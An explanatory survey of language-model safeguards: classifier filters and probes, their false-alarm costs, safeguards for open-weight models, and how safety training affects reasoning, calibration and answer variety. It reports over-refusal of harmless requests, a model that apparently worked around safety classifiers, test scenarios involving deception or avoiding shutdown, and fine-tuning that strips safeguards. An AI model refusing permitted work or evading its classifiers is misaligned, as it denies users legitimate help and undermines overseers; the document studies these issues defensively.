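| Safety training and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

These prompts make safety training look less effective than it is, so it appears to do almost nothing here. The testers worked against a model that already had safety training, and many reworded their questions until they were barely harmful. That rewording is also why so few prompts succeeded against a model with no safeguards.

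On a new set of jailbreak attempts, safety training alone let 86% through, and adding an improved filter for chemical weapons reduced this to under 5%. The filter refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which is only about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal rate also depends on how much the rule bans. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with their broader rule on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

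Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computing that Anthropic's filters need. They first had one classifier read the request and the answer together, because an answer can look innocent on its own. This worked better but took 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. They then put a classifier that uses less computing in front of it, which passes on only suspicious exchanges. This first classifier can raise many false alarms because they only lead to a second check.

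In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already computes while writing its answer. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe leaves the model unchanged, but it needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that buys only a model's answers can't use one.

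Cunningham and colleagues counted a failure as serious if one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Filter | Computing, relative to the older pair | Attempts by testers | Serious failures | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
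| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. If the older pair added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add less than 1%. The evidence that it also stops more attacks is weaker. At the older pair's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, with substantial effort and automated tools.

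The refusal rate improved less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

### A million harmless requests

Small false-alarm rates still affect many people when a service is large. Out of a million harmless requests, these systems would refuse:

| System | False-alarm rate | Harmless requests refused |
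|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved filter, broad weapons rule | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Improved filter, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| 2026 system | 0.05% | 500 |

The table treats every refusal in ordinary traffic as a false alarm, which is nearly right if dangerous requests are very rare.

Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can also be harmless. Suppose that 20 dangerous requests arrive along with the million harmless ones, and the 2026 system catches 19 of them. It then blocks 519 requests, of which fewer than 4% are dangerous. A company that closed the account of everyone it blocked would punish about 26 innocent people for each guilty one, or 200 if the false-alarm rate were 0.38%.

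The false alarms don't fall evenly on users either. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. If chemistry makes up 1% of the million harmless requests but 400 of the 500 false alarms, then 4% of chemistry requests are refused, compared with 0.01% of all others. An average rate can hide this difference, just as overall accuracy can hide a gap between groups of borrowers, so a developer would have to measure refusals by subject to see it.

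### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Any difference in how the two behave must therefore come from outside the model.

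Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards both inside and outside the model. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems outside the model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic also analyzes past use for patterns of misuse.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. At launch in June 2026, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a new classifier had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which took far less work than retraining Fable would have.

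Developers can also tighten a filter quickly. In June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Much of the burden still falls on professional biologists. As of August, Fable sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. To address this, Anthropic verifies researchers and gives them access with looser safeguards. This is in effect a separate threshold for one group, like the lender's, except that people have to prove they belong to the group.

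Filters can also reduce performance on tasks unrelated to the rule. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports from Anthropic's figures that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line computer tasks. The two had identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the weaker model that took over flagged requests, so a developer has to secure that model too.

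Unlike a credit score, a language model that acts on a computer can interfere with a filter. Anthropic's safety report on the 5.1 models mentions rare cases in which Mythos worked around safety classifiers. Together with some related behaviour, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

Safeguards now affect when Anthropic releases a model. In November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Eadicicco (2026) reported this in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, drawing on *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By contrast, Anthropic had earlier launched Fable 5 with an overly broad filter rather than wait weeks or months for a better one.

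### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. A developer can publish a filter with the model but can't make users run it. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* points out that filtering requests and training the model to refuse are plausible safeguards only if people have to use the model through a service that the developer monitors.

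Training a model to refuse fails for a different reason: users can undo it by fine-tuning a downloaded copy. O'Brien and colleagues found in earlier research that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid existing protections. Their own models, trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the risky topics. They also compared data filtering with circuit breaking, which, after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the knowledge that data filtering had kept out.

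O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, since anyone able to run 100 could run more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get. The harmless text they used as a stand-in, together with related datasets and tests, cost its makers more than $200,000.

Users can't reactivate an ability that a model never learned, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states, but they can still teach it to the model. The protection therefore depends on how much work this takes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to increase that work. While pretraining a model on filtered data, they interleaved steps that trained it to predict the unwanted text less well. In a test on medical text with a 1-billion-parameter model, bringing the model's predictions of that text up to an unfiltered model's level took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning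 text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to keep, though this trade-off improved with model size.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the risky topics when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination the researchers tried resisted testers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

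Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or willing to help with a crime without precise knowledge, whereas specific scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a developer can remove. They haven't tested this hypothesis directly.

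Some developers already filter the training data for models they publish. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight model.

The method could also be useful for models that stay on a developer's own servers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. This would resemble Fable and Mythos, except that the models themselves would differ, so getting past a classifier wouldn't be enough to reach the missing knowledge. The developer would have to pay for two pretraining runs, or at least for a second model that diverges from the first. O'Brien and colleagues propose a cheaper arrangement in which everyone uses the filtered model, but only trusted users get a version connected to a database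 of the missing knowledge. This makes use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when given it.

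## What safety training does to a language model's abilities

Training under a fairness constraint can discard useful information, and safety training might do the same to a language model. Safety training is meant to make a model refuse requests such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. If it also makes the model worse at algebra, the model has lost a permitted ability that a different way of training might have kept. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or the safety tax.

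### What to measure

Most studies compare benchmark scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax on a set of general tests as

tax = score before safety training − score after it

*SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same difference for reasoning tests but counts only drops, so a model whose reasoning improves has a tax of zero. A lower score can come from wrong answers or refusals, since both score zero, so researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests.

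Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, its calibration error is 20 percentage points. Researchers measure variety by asking a model the same question many times and checking how much the answers differ in meaning.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They tried two sets of answers. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. SafeChain has long reasoning that another model wrote.

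| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model very safe, but it reasoned worse than the ordinary model it came from. The average covers three tests, one with only 30 questions, but the loss is just as clear on the test with 500 mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 91.6% to 48.8%.

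The results for two other reasoning models were mixed. On graduate-level science questions, training on SafeChain lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only one percentage point. It lowered LIMO's score by eight points and did not make LIMO safer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

The DirectRefusal experiment doesn't establish that safety itself made the model worse at mathematics. The training data contained no ordinary problems to maintain the model's other abilities, and every example showed the model reasoning briefly and then stopping. The model may have learned to stop reasoning early, whatever the question. The experiment had no control for this, such as a copy trained on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short, fixed reasoning. If that copy also got worse at mathematics, safety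 would not be the cause.

### Examples in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain, which a related DeepSeek model had written, did the least damage to the DeepSeek model. They suggested that a model loses less ability when the safety examples resemble its own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They asked the model to put each safety example into its own words, and kept the original when the rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions. Then they trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten ones, with the same settings.

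The model was related to the first but smaller, with 7 billion parameters. At the start, its average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% and it gave safe answers 38.3% of the time.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
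| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the loss with DirectRefusal, over half with R1-ACT and a fifth with STAR-1. The model, the method and the number of examples stayed the same, so badly chosen examples account for most of the loss with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT.

The exact figures are less certain. In one follow-up experiment, Xie and colleagues raised the number of original examples from 100 to 600, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In another, they kept the total at 600 and raised the rewritten share from zero to 100%, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both appear to include a model trained on 600 original examples, but its accuracy is 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second.

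They also found that ten examples were enough to teach refusal, raising the share of safe answers from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They infer that the model could already recognise harmful requests and that training mainly activated this knowledge. If so, training on a thousand near-identical refusals adds little safety while further weakening the model's reasoning.

### Refusing or forgetting

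Many of the lost benchmark points may be refusals. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, fine-tuned three ordinary chat models on 4,000 jailbreak attempts paired with safe answers. In some runs, the model imitated the safe answers. In others, it learned from pairs of safe and harmful answers by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

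| Training | Successful jailbreaks | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Imitation, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Imitation, with 12,000 general examples added | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| DPO, safety data only | 6.5% | 11.8% | 45.8% |
| Imitation, safety data only, LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

The knowledge test, MMLU, is multiple-choice with four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge and guessed would still score about 25%. A score of 9% means that the model often didn't choose an option. Mou and colleagues read the answers of the models whose scores collapsed on this test and found frequent refusals of harmless requests. The DPO model's mathematics score also didn't change while its knowledge score fell by 43 points, which would be strange if training had damaged the model generally. The 13-point loss in mathematics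 after imitation is harder to explain without some loss of ability.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using careful prompting or a few worked examples to test whether training has erased an ability or only suppressed it. If the ability comes back, it was suppressed. Running this test on the models in *Safety Tax* would show whether they can still do the mathematics.

Adding general examples restored Llama's knowledge score but left it almost as easy to jailbreak on this test as before. On two other jailbreak tests, the mixture kept more of the improvement in safety. Mou and colleagues tried several mixtures and found that those preserving more general ability produced somewhat less safe models. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning can make a model reject harmless queries.

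### Limiting what training can change

The last row of the table uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model's weights are mostly in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W that it adapts and learns a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16 million numbers independently, while LoRA with a rank of 1 learns only 8,000. LoRA keeps the original weights, so the developer can remove the correction later.

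With LoRA, Llama kept its scores almost intact and resisted nearly every jailbreak, without any general examples in the training data. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, had found much the same for three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the DirectRefusal data that did so much damage in *Safety Tax*. A rank of 1 was enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and keep their reasoning close to the original. Scores fell slightly on some tests, such as programming for the largest model, and rose on others.

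Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model in which the old ability and the safety task depend on different directions in the input. In safety data, the directions that matter for the old ability contain only noise, so the best weights for them are zero, and full fine-tuning erases the ability. With LoRA, the error on the old task is at most about

C × extra rank / intrinsic dimension of the old ability

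Here C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, the extra rank is the rank beyond what the safety task requires, and the intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions over which the old ability is spread. In the simulations, the intrinsic dimension ranged from 1.2 to 118.5. With one unit of extra rank, the limit is 83% of C at the lowest dimension and 0.8% at the highest. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is simple and the old ability is complex, which is plausibly the case when a model that can reason is trained to refuse.

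They tested this prediction on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, assuming that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. But Mou and colleagues found that LoRA worked well on larger chat models, though one had a moderate loss. The size of the model or the choice of data may therefore matter more than the theory implies.

In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, according to Mou and colleagues, but in directions that overlapped much less with those the model already used. The amount of change therefore doesn't explain the difference between the methods. The choice of examples also matters. When Xie and colleagues used a compressed form of LoRA, training on the original safety examples didn't change how often the model gave safe answers to their jailbreak tests. With rewritten examples, safe answers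 rose to 98.7% and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above its starting level.

Narrow training evidently damages a model's abilities, whether or not its subject is safety. Mou and colleagues trained one LoRA correction for Llama on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples, and both reduced general performance more than the safety correction did. *MetaGDPO* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on difficult mathematics lowered one reasoning model's score on school-level problems by 40%, and another's by more than 50%. A comparison is still missing between full fine-tuning of a reasoning model on safety data and on matched data about another subject.

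Other methods aim for the same result. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates its own safety examples, while *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* limits each training step to directions that, to a first approximation, don't affect general performance. Earlier work merged a model's weights from before and after preference training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging was the most effective of several remedies in one large study. It also defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training, which is too strong given the LoRA results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, takes the more defensible position that the evidence shows neither that the loss is unavoidable nor that later training changes only a model's style.

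### Confidence after preference training

In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 made it widely known that a pretrained model could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and become less so after further training. Calibration also differed greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on medical exam questions, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

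Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested the effect on calibration using open-ended questions. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, pretrained models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family, the pretrained model and a version trained by imitation were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO.

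Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it overconfident, for a reason that has little to do with safety. Suppose that for many questions, a model can tell only that answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. Pretraining leads the model to give A 70% of the time, since any other share would raise its loss. If the developer then rewards each correct answer with one point, A averages 0.7 points and B averages 0.3. By the formula in the previous section, with β = 0.1, the model will now give A 99% of the time. Its accuracy on a single attempt rises from 58% to 70%, but it now has 99% confidence in an answer that is right 70% of the time.

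A developer can correct this after training by temperature scaling, which divides the numbers behind the model's probabilities by a constant. In the example, a constant of about 5.7 brings 99% back to 70%. On questions where A has a 60% chance of being right, training raises the model's confidence to 92%, and the same constant returns it to 60%. The model has kept the information about how sure it should be, just as moving a threshold leaves a lender's score intact. The correction is less neat in real models, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports better results from changing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

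Overconfidence was still a problem in 2026. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that training on instructions and preferences hurts calibration even when accuracy improves, partly because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes four open models as poorly calibrated after preference training, but it chose them for that reason, so they don't show how common the problem is. Training after pretraining doesn't have to hurt calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that improved calibration without reducing accuracy by using the model's own confidence as the reward.

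To isolate the effect of safety examples on calibration, a developer would have to run the same preference training with and without them and compare the two models. The studies described here compare methods or stages of training, so they can't separate the effect of the safety examples from that of the rest of the preference training.

### Fewer different answers

Preference training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from two versions of Qwen3-14B. The pretrained version averaged 9.3 distinct answers per question, and the chat version averaged 3.6. The paper attributes the difference to alignment, but safety training was only one of many kinds of training the chat version had received.

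Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers per question on 15 tasks. The figures are percentages of the pretrained model's variety:

| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
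|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating answers from two other models. The Instruct version learned from a broader set of answers and lost more of its variety later. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that when the loss happens depends on the training data as well as the method.

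Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Among correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. On school mathematics, the pretrained model solved 56% of problems in one attempt and the Think version solved 93%. Given 16 attempts, every version solved 94% to 97%, so training had made the model more reliable at something it could already do.

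The loss of variety matters more where there isn't one right answer. On questions about contested values, the Think version lost 78% of its variety. Readers may still prefer the trained versions' stories, since a language model acting as judge preferred them to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Not every model loses variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the task.

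Safety examples are a small part of this training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a close copy of the Olmo 3 Instruct recipe, in which safety made up about 7% of the conversations the model learned to imitate and 10% of the preference pairs. Safety examples are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the lost variety, but they could still have a large effect, since ten examples were enough to teach a model to refuse. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this, but because the Olmo data are public, someone could repeat the training without the safety examples to find out.

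### Safety data from the start of pretraining

A developer who removes knowledge from a model on purpose intends some loss of ability. Finding out whether other abilities suffer requires pretraining two models that differ only in the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with text relevant to weapons and found that removing it had little effect on general test scores. Tice and colleagues did it with text about AI. They replaced about 9% of the pretraining documents with other text and gave both models the same later training. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven general tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

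Averages like these can hide a loss in a related subject, so a developer who removes text about dangerous viruses should also test the model on vaccines and ordinary virology.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding text to the training data. They generated documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision and act well, and made these about 1% of the data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which might involve deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

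| Pretraining data | Harmful choices | Average on general tests after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 49% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 48% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 45% |

The improvement carried over to scenarios for which the researchers had generated no documents, where harmful choices fell from 40% to 6%. It also lasted after both models received the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added examples then made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

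Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well and lowered the average test score by two points instead of four. General knowledge scores fell from 53% to 47% with these late additions, although Tice and colleagues describe those scores as largely unaffected and call the overall drop minimal. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models are also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting well in a real task.

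### Teaching a model when to help

A model can keep its test scores and still become less useful if it refuses too many harmless requests. Xie and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Their model refused none of these requests before safety training and half of them after training on about 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal or STAR-1.

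After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, the model refused only 19% of harmless requests. That dataset contains both harmful and harmless requests, and each example includes an assessment of whether the request is harmful before the answer. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, it refused 56% of harmless requests. The number of examples changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including harmless requests. But it suggests that a model needs examples of when to help as well as when to refuse. Developers can also train on answers that are safe but still useful, such as explaining how a poison harms the body without saying how to make it. The experiments on reasoning in this section didn't test that approach separately.

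Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, argue that training on examples full of explicit safety rules leads a model to link remembering a rule with refusing. Their model instead looks up the rules when it judges that it needs them, and they report better overall performance than the methods they compared it with. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI describes related work on training methods that would teach models why the company's principles matter, because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

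A developer could test this idea by training one copy of a model on rules and another on the same rules with reasons, then comparing their refusals, reasoning and calibration on requests the rules don't cover. The developer should also be careful about what it rewards, because training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative.
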